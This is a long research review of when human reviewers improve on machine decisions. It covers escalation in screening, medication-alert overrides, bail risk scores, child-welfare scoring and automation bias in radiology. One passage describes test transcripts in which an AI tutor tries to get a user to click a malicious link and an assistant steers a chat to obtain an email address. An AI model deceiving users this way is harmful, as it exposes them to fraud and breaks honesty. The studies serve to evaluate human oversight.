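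The trial assigned women to AI support at random, so it is strong evidence for the arrangement as a whole, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from the readers. The AI both assigned scans to readers and marked suspicious areas on the images. The extra cancers detected might be due to the marks, to putting the second reader where the risk was highest, or to both. Wrong marks can also mislead readers. The trial did not measure how accurate the radiologists would have been on the high-risk scans without the AI's help. It also did not test what happens when people see only the hard cases, because at least one person read every scan and the AI's coverage, the share of cases it settled alone, was therefore zero.

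*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set threshold, the scan went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Because the radiologists and the AI read the scans separately, the records from a system like this can be used to tell which cancers only the AI flagged and which the radiologists would have found anyway.

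### Hard questions and lay reviewers

The clearest evidence against relying on people comes from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with 420 paid online participants on the same questions. The questions covered science, fact-finding, puzzles, long documents and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. On the main test set of 952 questions, the model was right on 68.9%. Participants were right on 43.5% individually, and their majority answer was right on 49.9%.

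The researchers then selected the questions on which the model's confidence was lowest, the ones a designer would be most likely to escalate. They compared three conditions on 122 of these questions. Some participants worked without the study's assistance. Others saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. A third group worked on subtasks. The model broke each question into about nine parts and answered those on which its confidence was high. The participant answered the rest, and the model assembled a final answer.

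| | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) | All 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted people | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| People shown two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| People given subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Model alone | 100% | 0% | 37.7% |

Giving all 122 questions to an unassisted person would have lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points, although the researchers' statistical model found no significant difference between people alone and the AI alone. People were least accurate on the questions where their help was needed, getting fewer than one in five right.

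Seeing two answers helped people mostly when the model was already right. Their accuracy rose by 17 points in those cases, a statistically significant gain, but the five-point gain when the model was wrong was not significant. This help made people about as accurate as the model alone, so they weren't much of a safeguard against its errors.

Subtasks made little difference to overall accuracy because the gains and losses cancelled out. On questions that need several separate facts, they raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 45% to 55%. They failed on every deception question. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model turned this into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, none of which were about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

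If someone had known whether to trust the person or the model on each of the 122 questions, better routing would have raised accuracy to only 49.7% with unassisted individuals, because both were wrong the rest of the time. Over the full test set, the best practical rule for choosing between people and the model raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain the study was far too small to distinguish from chance.

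Several features of the experiment limit how far its results generalize. The participants had experience evaluating AI, but they weren't experts in the subjects, and some of the science questions were meant for people with doctorates. An engineer who reviews changes to familiar software has a much better chance of judging correctly. The "unassisted" participants could search the internet and consult other AI tools, so some of their errors may also have come from AI. Different questions would be hard for a stronger model, which would probably leave people with fewer easy ones.

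### What the meta-analyses measure

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which uses standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.23).

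The average conceals a split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made things worse than leaving the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study that used the same design for both:

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
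| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. This hypothesis fits both rows.

The headline figure is good evidence that adding a person's judgement to every decision can hurt, but weak evidence about handing over selected cases. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the AI gave advice on each case and a person made the final decision, whereas escalation divides the cases between them. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance. Their combined result was slightly positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, includes both a substantial loss and a large gain.

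The same result has appeared with newer technology. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant the problem was fading. But in October 2026 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *AutoAnalysis*, published a new analysis of 420 papers on generative AI, few of which were in the 2024 analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, which is encouraging for escalation, though the paper presents this as a hypothesis to test. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes included the AI's performance alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, with small human checks, so individual entries may contain errors.

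One possible reason for the poor results is that people in these experiments rarely learn whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had conditions in which participants got the correct answer after each case. Combinations did somewhat better in those conditions (g = 0.12, compared with −0.17 without feedback), although neither figure was clearly different from zero. No experiment had varied the feedback on purpose, so something else about those studies might explain the difference. Moderators, claims officers and other reviewers in real organisations may also rarely learn how their hard cases turned out.

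### Why people and machines fail on the same cases

People complement a machine when they have different information or make different errors. At one US screening centre where Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC, the radiologists could consult three-dimensional breast images as well as ordinary mammograms. CoDoC did better there than either the radiologists or the AI alone.

People and AI systems can be good at different cases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a 2025 study of liver scarring, found that radiologists were better at recognising advanced disease and the AI was better at recognising early disease. Xu and colleagues found that, in one set of deception transcripts, people caught social manipulation that the model missed, such as an assistant steering a conversation to get someone's email address, while the model caught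 technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups that mixed people and AI models were the most accurate, because their errors differed and cancelled out. However, those groups pooled everyone's answers on every case, which takes more work than escalation.

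Errors are correlated when a person is more likely to be wrong on cases the machine gets wrong. This may happen because both learned from the same literature and data, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes, or because the evidence is missing. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the original scans of 46 women with interval cancers, this time knowing about the cancer. In 41% of the scans they still saw no sign of it, so a different reviewer would not have helped those women.

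*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives counts that show the effect of correlated errors. In one of its seven clinical datasets, 21 endoscopists diagnosed bowel lesions from 504 video clips before seeing a real AI tool's answer.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopist right | 6,637 | 1,494 |
| Endoscopist wrong | 1,078 | 1,371 |

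The endoscopists were right in 77% of all cases, compared with 73% for the AI. But their accuracy was 86% where the AI was right and only 52% where it was wrong. If their errors had been unrelated to the AI's, both would have been wrong in about 660 cases, but both were wrong in 1,371. An organisation that expected 77% accuracy on the AI's failures would therefore overestimate the endoscopists' accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

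The strength of the correlation varies a great deal. Clinicians did worse where the AI was wrong in all seven datasets, but the gap ranged from one percentage point for spinal X-rays to 39 points for signs of inflammation in the small bowel. Five of the datasets used a simulated AI, whose errors may not resemble those of a real one. The two that used a real AI also had very different gaps, one point for spinal X-rays and 34 points for bowel lesions.

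The table also shows when escalation pays. Replacing the machine's answer with a person's makes no difference where both are right or both are wrong. It gains the cases in the top right cell and loses those in the bottom left, so the change in accuracy is

a_h − b = (share where only the person is right) − (share where only the machine is right)

where b, as before, is the machine's accuracy on the escalated cases. Now let q be the share of escalated cases that the machine would have got wrong, w the person's accuracy on those and r the person's accuracy on the others. Then a_h = q · w + (1 − q) · r and b = 1 − q, and escalation raises accuracy if

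q > (1 − r) / (1 − r + w)

For the endoscopists, w is 52% and r is 86%, so escalation helps as long as the AI would have been wrong on more than 21% of the cases it hands over. For the unassisted participants in Xu and colleagues' experiment, w is 19.3% and r is 43.5%, and the threshold is about 75%. The model was wrong on only 62% of the 122 questions, which is why handing them over did harm. (Using the formula for a different q assumes that w and r would stay the same, and they may not.)

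When people and the AI tend to make errors on the same cases, good escalation can lower fallback accuracy. Suppose an escalation rule picked cases for the endoscopists so well that the AI would have been wrong on half of them. The endoscopists' fallback accuracy would fall from 77% to 69%, because more of their cases would be hard for people too, but they would correct far more of the AI's errors. A manager who looked only at their accuracy might conclude that they had got worse.

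### The measurement that would settle it

A hospital or software company cannot learn from these studies whether its own reviewers help. It has to compare them with the machine on the same escalated cases. It can run the system with the escalation rule it intends to use, draw a random sample of the escalated cases, and record the answer the machine would have given if forced to choose. The usual reviewers then settle those cases under normal conditions, without seeing the machine's answers, and the organisation scores both sets of answers against a reference standard.

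Suppose that out of 200 escalated cases, the reviewer and the machine are both right on 90, only the reviewer on 50, only the machine on 30, and neither on 30. Fallback accuracy is 70% and the machine's accuracy is 60%, so the reviewers add ten percentage points on these cases. If the system escalates 20% of its work, they add two points to its total accuracy. Even perfect routing would leave the 30 cases that both got wrong. For those, the organisation needs a different expert, more information or a way to postpone the decision.

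It should also do the count separately for each important kind of case. In the deception transcripts, people did better on one kind of threat and the model did better on another, which an average would have hidden.

Past records can provide a first estimate of people's accuracy on these cases with little work, as they did for CoDoC, if they include the machine's score, an independent human opinion and the outcome. Sometimes the records are enough to rule out escalation, as with the two strongest tuberculosis systems. Outcomes can take years to arrive, and the MASAI researchers had to wait two years to count interval cancers.

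The organisation should also check a sample of the cases the machine doesn't escalate. On the deception transcripts, the confidence of Xu and colleagues' model predicted whether its answers were right no better than a coin toss. In one set, the model was wrong about 40% of the time while its confidence stayed high. People caught some of those errors, but an escalation rule based on confidence would rarely have sent them the cases.

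## How often people are right when they overrule a machine

People also overrule machines that haven't flagged a case as uncertain. Most of the evidence on how well they do this comes from hospitals, because prescribing software logs the warnings that doctors dismiss. Expert panels usually find that most of these overrides were justified, but largely because so many of the warnings were unhelpful. There is less evidence on officials, and it is mixed. Most of the bail judges in one large study did worse than the risk score they overrode, while child-welfare workers noticed many wrong scores.

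### How doctors override a medication alert

When a doctor enters a prescription, the software compares it with the patient's record (other drugs, allergies, age, kidney function) and with a database of rules. If a rule matches, an alert appears. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, describe a system with about 5,000 rules on drug interactions, which 36 primary care practices in the Boston area used. It had three levels of alert:

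- Level 1, for life-threatening interactions: the doctor must stop one of the drugs to proceed.
- Level 2, for interactions likely to cause serious injury: the doctor can cancel the order or override the alert, and has to pick a reason for an override, such as "will monitor as recommended".
- Level 3, for less serious interactions: the alert appears without interrupting the doctor.

A doctor overrides an alert by keeping the prescription as it was, but overrides can be hard to count. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, studied an emergency department in Seoul where alerts appeared as text beside the order and needed no response. According to the software's log, doctors had heeded 182 of the 382 alerts sampled. But in many of those cases, they had deleted the order and then entered the same one again within 48 hours. When the researchers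 counted these cases as overrides, only 27 of the 382 alerts did not count as overrides.

To find out whether overrides were right, researchers give a sample of them to a panel of pharmacists, doctors or nurses. The panel writes criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and published research, then applies them to the patients' charts. For example, Slight and colleagues accepted the override reason "patient has already tolerated combination" only if at least five half-lives had passed since the patient started the newer drug. A half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of a drug.

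### What the panels found

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that panels judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Both varied with the type of alert.

| Alert type | Share of alerts overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
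|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

The review's list of individual studies also includes a lower figure for kidney alerts, 12%. These ranges are too wide to give a typical accuracy for overrides. Hospitals use different rules, show alerts at different thresholds and judge overrides by different criteria.

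Slight and colleagues' study is useful because the hospitals had already removed many unimportant alerts. Doctors still overrode 60% of the Level 2 interaction alerts. The researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 338 of the 496 appropriate, or 68.2%. Most of the other 158 exposed patients to specific dangers, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. Since the sample came from the heaviest overriders, the share of appropriate overrides may be higher among prescribers in general.

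*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined two Saudi hospitals whose software produced 4.4 million alerts for 5.1 million drug orders. Doctors overrode 95.2% of the alerts. About 80% of the alerts warned of a duplicate drug, and some of these were useless. For example, a doctor who wanted to give nine milligrams of warfarin, a blood thinner, had to combine tablets of different strengths, and the software could treat each extra tablet as a duplicate.

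Two pharmacists judged 244 of 307 sampled overrides (79.5%) appropriate. The sample had similar numbers of most alert types, so it gave rare types far more weight than they have in practice. Weighting each type by how often doctors overrode it raises the figure to about 87%. The most worrying result is that only 62% of overrides of drug allergy alerts were appropriate, and only 43% in a category called new drug allergy. These alerts were under 1% of the total, so an organisation that watched only its overall figure could miss a serious problem with them.

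### Alert precision and override accuracy

Whether doctors who override 95% of alerts are being careless depends on how many of those alerts were worth heeding. Alert precision is the share of alerts worth heeding, and override accuracy is the share of overrides that are right. Park and colleagues' panel judged both the alert and the doctor's response, so their counts can be used to calculate each measure separately.

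| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert relevant to the patient | 13 | 15 |
| Alert not relevant | 8 | 340 |

In six more cases, all with irrelevant alerts, the panel could not decide whether the response was right. The results are:

- alert precision: 28 of 382, or 7%
- override accuracy: 340 of 355, or 96%
- hit rate, the share of risky prescriptions that doctors stopped after an alert: 13 of 28, or 46%

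The doctors overrode 355 of the 382 alerts, and a doctor who made no mistakes would have overridden 354. Their override rate was therefore almost exactly right, yet they wrongly overrode more than half of the relevant alerts. Their overall score doesn't reveal this either. They responded correctly to 353 alerts, one fewer than if they had overridden every alert without reading it.

The general relationship is simple. Let m be the alert precision, u the share of unhelpful alerts that doctors override, and v the share of relevant alerts that they override. Then

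override accuracy = (1 − m) · u / [(1 − m) · u + m · v]

A doctor who overrides every alert has u = v = 1 and an override accuracy of 1 − m, which was 93% in Seoul. This is the baseline that doctors using their judgement should exceed. Suppose the hospital improved its software until half the alerts were relevant, and the doctors still overrode 96% of the unhelpful alerts and 54% of the relevant ones. Their override accuracy would fall from 96% to 64%, although their judgement was no worse. This may be part of the reason Slight and colleagues found a lower figure in a system with better alerts.

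Park and colleagues chose 20 drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts, and left out interaction alerts, so 7% is not the precision of the whole system. Precision also depends on what "worth heeding" means. In the Saudi study, the pharmacists found that 80% of alerts had appeared appropriately, but they meant that the software had followed its own rules, and an alert that does so can still be irrelevant to the patient. Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, rated the content of alerts at a German hospital separately from their relevance to the patient.

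Machine learning has not solved the problem of low precision. The Epic Sepsis Model is a program built into electronic medical records that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested its second version on 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. Precision was 14.5% when only each patient's highest score counted. But the program updates its score repeatedly, and precision across all the individual predictions was 4%. Clinicians who dismissed 100 such warnings would be right about 96 times, and the other four dismissals could delay urgent treatment.

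*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) calculated the effect of silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one. The number of alerts fell substantially, but precision stayed low.

A high override rate alone is therefore not evidence of carelessness. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, makes the same point, noting that an override may reflect a duplicate message or a known exception. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that frequent false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the true ones. Habit could explain the 15 relevant alerts that doctors overrode in Seoul, though that study did not test this.

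### How far to trust the panels

Panels judge overrides with hindsight, because they can take their time reading the whole chart, including what happened later, while the doctor may have had a few seconds to decide. If reviewers know that a patient came to harm, they may be more likely to call the override a mistake.

Reviewers also disagree with each other. Researchers measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 if two reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. The studies in Poly and colleagues' review reported values from 0.79 to 0.97, which is excellent. Park and colleagues reported only 0.47 for the relevance of alerts and 0.28 for the doctors' responses. Kappa tends to be low when nearly every case falls into one category, as happened here, so the reviewers may have agreed more often than 0.28 suggests. High agreement doesn't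 prove accuracy, because two reviewers who apply the same mistaken criterion will agree.

Many panels count an override as appropriate if the doctor promises to monitor the patient, which is a questionable criterion. Slight and colleagues found that the monitoring took place in 43 of the 121 appropriate overrides in which the prescriber had chosen "will monitor as recommended". Across all 338 appropriate overrides, the prescriber had done what the situation required in 214. If an override counts as right only when the follow-up also happens, the success rate falls from 68% to 43% of the original 496 overrides. In the Saudi hospitals, 68% of the free-text explanations for overrides were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

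Data on harm would be a better check, but only five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review had any. In one, set in intensive care, there were 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. This suggests that the panel's judgements tracked something real. However, the sickest patients may have had more of both, and a panel that knew about the injuries could have produced some of the association itself. The figures also mean that most inappropriate overrides led to no recorded injury, so a count of injuries alone would miss most bad decisions. (The choice of reference standard for a planned test is a separate problem, with more options than a retrospective panel has.)

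Most of the studies also sampled only alerts that doctors overrode. Without data on the alerts that doctors followed, nobody can calculate a hit rate or find out how often doctors changed a good prescription because of a bad alert.

### Judges who depart from a risk score

Bail decisions allow a different test because they can be checked against defendants' later conduct. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges decide whether to release people before trial. By law, they may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again. An algorithm scores that risk from facts such as age and criminal record and recommends release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of all cases and in 54% of those where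 it recommended detention.

Comparing the judges with the algorithm is difficult because a detained defendant can't miss court or commit a new offence outside. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns who was right. Angelova and colleagues dealt with this in four steps:

1. They used the fact that the court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random within a given shift. Each judge therefore saw similar defendants.
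2. They took all defendants with risk scores below some cut-off and compared judges who released different shares of them. By extending the trend to a release rate of 100%, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if everyone in the group had gone free.
3. They repeated this for many cut-offs, which gave the misconduct rate the algorithm would have produced at each release rate.
4. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. A judge who is merely more lenient than the algorithm, but ranks defendants in the same order, comes out level with it.

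They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, although this estimate has a standard error of 14 points. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the people the judges released, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone, so the people they detained would on average have been less likely to commit misconduct than the people they released.

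The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the rest, and for defendants who seemed similar, but they seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Skill was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.64 between judges' performance in the first and second halves of their cases.

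Judges may have other goals, such as preventing violence in particular, and accept more missed court dates in exchange. To test this, Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis counting only violent offences, and again weighting each offence by its cost to society. The results were similar. The analysis depends more fundamentally on the extrapolation in the second step, but several other ways of extrapolating also gave similar results.

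The finding may not hold for other courts. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which a judge was given a risk assessment for some cases but not others. The assessments did not improve the judge's decisions on cash bail, but decisions based on the risk score alone would have been worse. In *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, Dyevre concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

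### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see how people respond when a machine is wrong. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a program gave them a risk score from 1 to 20. It also flagged the highest-risk cases, which workers could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, which caused the program to show some incorrect scores.

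De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those shown to workers. Among cases that displayed a score from 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but about 30% of the others. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers recognised the higher risk from the call itself or from the county's records, which they could still consult.

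The recalculated score is only a prediction, so the researchers also checked what happened after an investigation. Among the investigated cases in the same range, the county later provided services in more than half of the underestimated ones and in 15% of the others. This is good evidence that many of the workers' decisions to overrule the low scores were right. But there is no such outcome for cases they chose not to investigate, and county staff also use their judgement when deciding whether to offer services.

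The workers did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the mistakenly flagged cases, compared with 66% of all flagged cases, which suggests some ability to spot the mistake. A reanalysis with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), compared the mistakenly flagged cases with unflagged ones instead. Workers seemed to investigate the mistakenly flagged cases more often, which hints at automation bias, but there were only 41 of them, too few to settle the matter. The reanalysis also found that the scoring errors were not random. Underestimated cases were riskier than their recalculated scores implied, so the comparison is less clean than an experiment would be.

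An experiment in another county, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), let teams of child-protection workers see a similar score for a randomly chosen subset of 4,681 reported families. Injury-related hospital admissions were 21% lower among children in the families whose scores were shown. The teams investigated no more families than before and did not simply pick those with high scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but they could not test this directly because letting the algorithm decide alone was neither legal nor practical.

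### Why judges and child-welfare workers differed

The findings differ partly because the studies measured different things. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured how people responded to wrong scores. Angelova and colleagues measured whether people's decisions were better overall, including when they departed from correct recommendations. A group can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Suppose a program gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the staff correct 60 of those but also overturn 90 correct answers. They have corrected most of the program's errors, but the total number of errors has risen from 100 to 130. The Allegheny data can't rule this out, though Grimon and Mills's results make it less likely for child welfare in general.

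The hotline workers also had more information than the bail judges. They had the caller's account and the county's full records, including the correct values for data the program had read as zeros. Many had also learned the job before the score existed. The judges usually decided from a short written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, and much of that report consisted of facts the algorithm had already used.

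How often people are right also depends on the type of error. When a program wrongly records that a family has no history with the agency, anyone who opens the file can see the mistake. A bail algorithm's errors are usually wrong predictions about what a stranger will do in the coming months, and the file may contain nothing that reveals them. Doctors who override a medication alert are more like the hotline staff, because they often know something specific that the rule doesn't account for, such as that the patient has taken both drugs for years.

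### What overrides reveal about escalated cases

None of these figures can substitute for fallback accuracy. A machine usually escalates cases because its confidence in them is low, so the mix of good and bad cases that reaches the reviewer may be very different from the mix behind these figures.

We can use the Seoul figures to estimate how much the mix of risky and sound prescriptions matters. The doctors there stopped 46% of the risky prescriptions and wrongly changed about 2% of the sound ones. Because few of the prescriptions were risky, the doctors responded correctly to at least 92% of alerts. If a better system escalated only doubtful prescriptions, half of them risky, the same hit rate and false alarm rate would give a fallback accuracy of 0.5 × 46% + 0.5 × 98% = 72%. Doctors might well pay more attention to such a queue and so do better, but we can't tell how much better from their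 record with the old alerts.

Overrides do give some clues about where escalation is likely to work. People improved on the machine when they had relevant information that it lacked, so an organisation should ask what information its reviewers will have that the machine won't. Grimon and Mills found that the benefits were concentrated in complex reports, including those the workers said they were unsure about. This is encouraging because such reports resemble escalated cases more than routine ones do. But the workers could see the score, and a reviewer who receives an escalation may get no recommendation.

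The bail study also suggests that the choice of reviewer can matter as much as the decision to have one. Skilled and unskilled judges had similar override rates and years of experience, so a court could not have used either to tell them apart. It would have had to compare their decisions with what defendants went on to do. Even with almost 38,000 cases, the estimates for most individual judges were too imprecise to rank them reliably.

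## Whether seeing the machine's answer weakens the second opinion

Reviewers usually see the AI's answer before they decide. That can help, because the AI may have noticed something they would miss, but it can also stop them from forming a separate view. Experiments have repeatedly found that people do worse when shown a wrong answer than when working alone. Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer has had mixed results. A large study of radiologists suggests that over-trust isn't the only cause, because people also misjudge how much new information the AI's answer contains.

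### How an answer becomes an anchor

Anchoring is the tendency of a first piece of information to pull later judgements towards it. A radiologist who sees "probably benign" beside a scan may look for signs that fit and stop after finding some. This can happen even to someone with little faith in the machine, if they start from its answer and adjust too little. Xu and colleagues suspect that some of their participants anchored on the AI's first suggestion and discounted the same AI's second.

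Suppose a reviewer copies the AI's answer in a share k of escalated cases, regardless of whether it is right, and works independently on the rest. The reviewer's accuracy is then

(1 − k) · a_h + k · b

where a_h is their accuracy when working alone and b is the machine's accuracy on the same cases. If those are 80% and 60%, a reviewer who copies half the time is right in 70% of cases, and half the benefit of escalating has gone. Copying also makes agreement worthless as evidence. Two separate assessments that match are some reason for confidence, but an assessment and its copy always match.

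An answer on the screen can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), with 876 participants, automatically displayed advice cut the rate of suspended judgement by 33 percentage points, and accuracy fell by 20 points. Raising the stakes restored some of the accuracy but did not detectably change the advice's effect on suspending judgement. This matters for escalation because the best response to a hard case is sometimes to ask for another test.

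### Mammogram readers and wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
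|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the second kind right. But the experiment probably overstates the danger in a clinic. The AI was simulated, and it gave ten correct answers before its first error, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Its 30% error rate was also far higher than a hospital should accept. And because every mammogram came with a suggestion, the results don't show how the radiologists would have rated those 12 images without one.

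*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) filled that gap, using a real commercial product. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and read them again with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The software misled readers mostly by leaving the cancer unmarked. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study likewise seemed to take a withheld prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

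The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. In one of these cases, shown in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on a normal mammogram when working alone, but only two did when they could see the AI's marks. Those marks had suspicion scores of 35% or less, so readers may have taken them as reassurance. The exact figures are uncertain because the study used ten readers, a test set full of AI errors and a fixed order of readings, but the results show that a reviewer can resist one kind of machine error and be badly misled by another.

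Experience may protect people better in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for weak, bulging arteries on brain scans. When the AI falsely flagged one, the share of "unremarkable" ratings dropped from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each group had only 30 such readings.

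### A heart-sound program that stops working

All of these studies mixed right and wrong advice in fixed proportions. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether people would notice an AI getting worse. They call their 48 participants physicians, but 18 (37.5%) were final-year medical students, 40% were junior doctors still in training, and 23% were experienced doctors.

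Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from a program that had supposedly been 96% accurate in earlier tests. The researchers had set the program's recommendations by hand so that 90% were right for the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last ten, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken.

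Half the participants saw the recommendation before they listened. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Their first answers measure unassisted accuracy, though for only 24 people.

Assisted accuracy averaged 81% in the first block and 58% in the last, while unassisted accuracy did not change significantly. From the second block on, participants did better than the failing program but worse than people did without it. In the last block every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so anyone who realised this could have scored 100% by always choosing the opposite. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the program had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

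Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the person alone. In the first block, the participants fell short of the first standard, scoring 81% with a program that was right 90% of the time. In the other three blocks, they fell short of the second. A hospital that checked only one standard would have missed some of these failures.

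A real program would rarely go from 90% to 0% in 40 cases, as the one in the experiment did, and its errors might be less obvious or come and go. The last block had two faults, so it is hard to tell which caused the result. Almost half the participants had no professional experience, although taking experience into account didn't change the findings. Participants had no patient to examine, so doctors at work would have more information, but they would also have less time and more distractions.

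### Answering before seeing the AI

The second group's procedure is an example of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a task so that people have to think before they accept an answer. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. In another version, people are asked why the AI might be wrong.

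With the heart sounds, participants who had to answer first were about as accurate overall as the other group, but less accurate in the last block (52% against 65%). They often gave up a sound first answer after comparing it with the program's. Their confidence in their first answers fell over the session, although those answers did not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who kept disagreeing with a program they believed to be 96% accurate doubted themselves instead of the program.

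A smaller study of mammograms also found little difference. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how six radiologists read cases in which researchers had shifted 30% of an AI's ratings by one category. The radiologists followed the wrong rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first and 33.9% when they had already answered.

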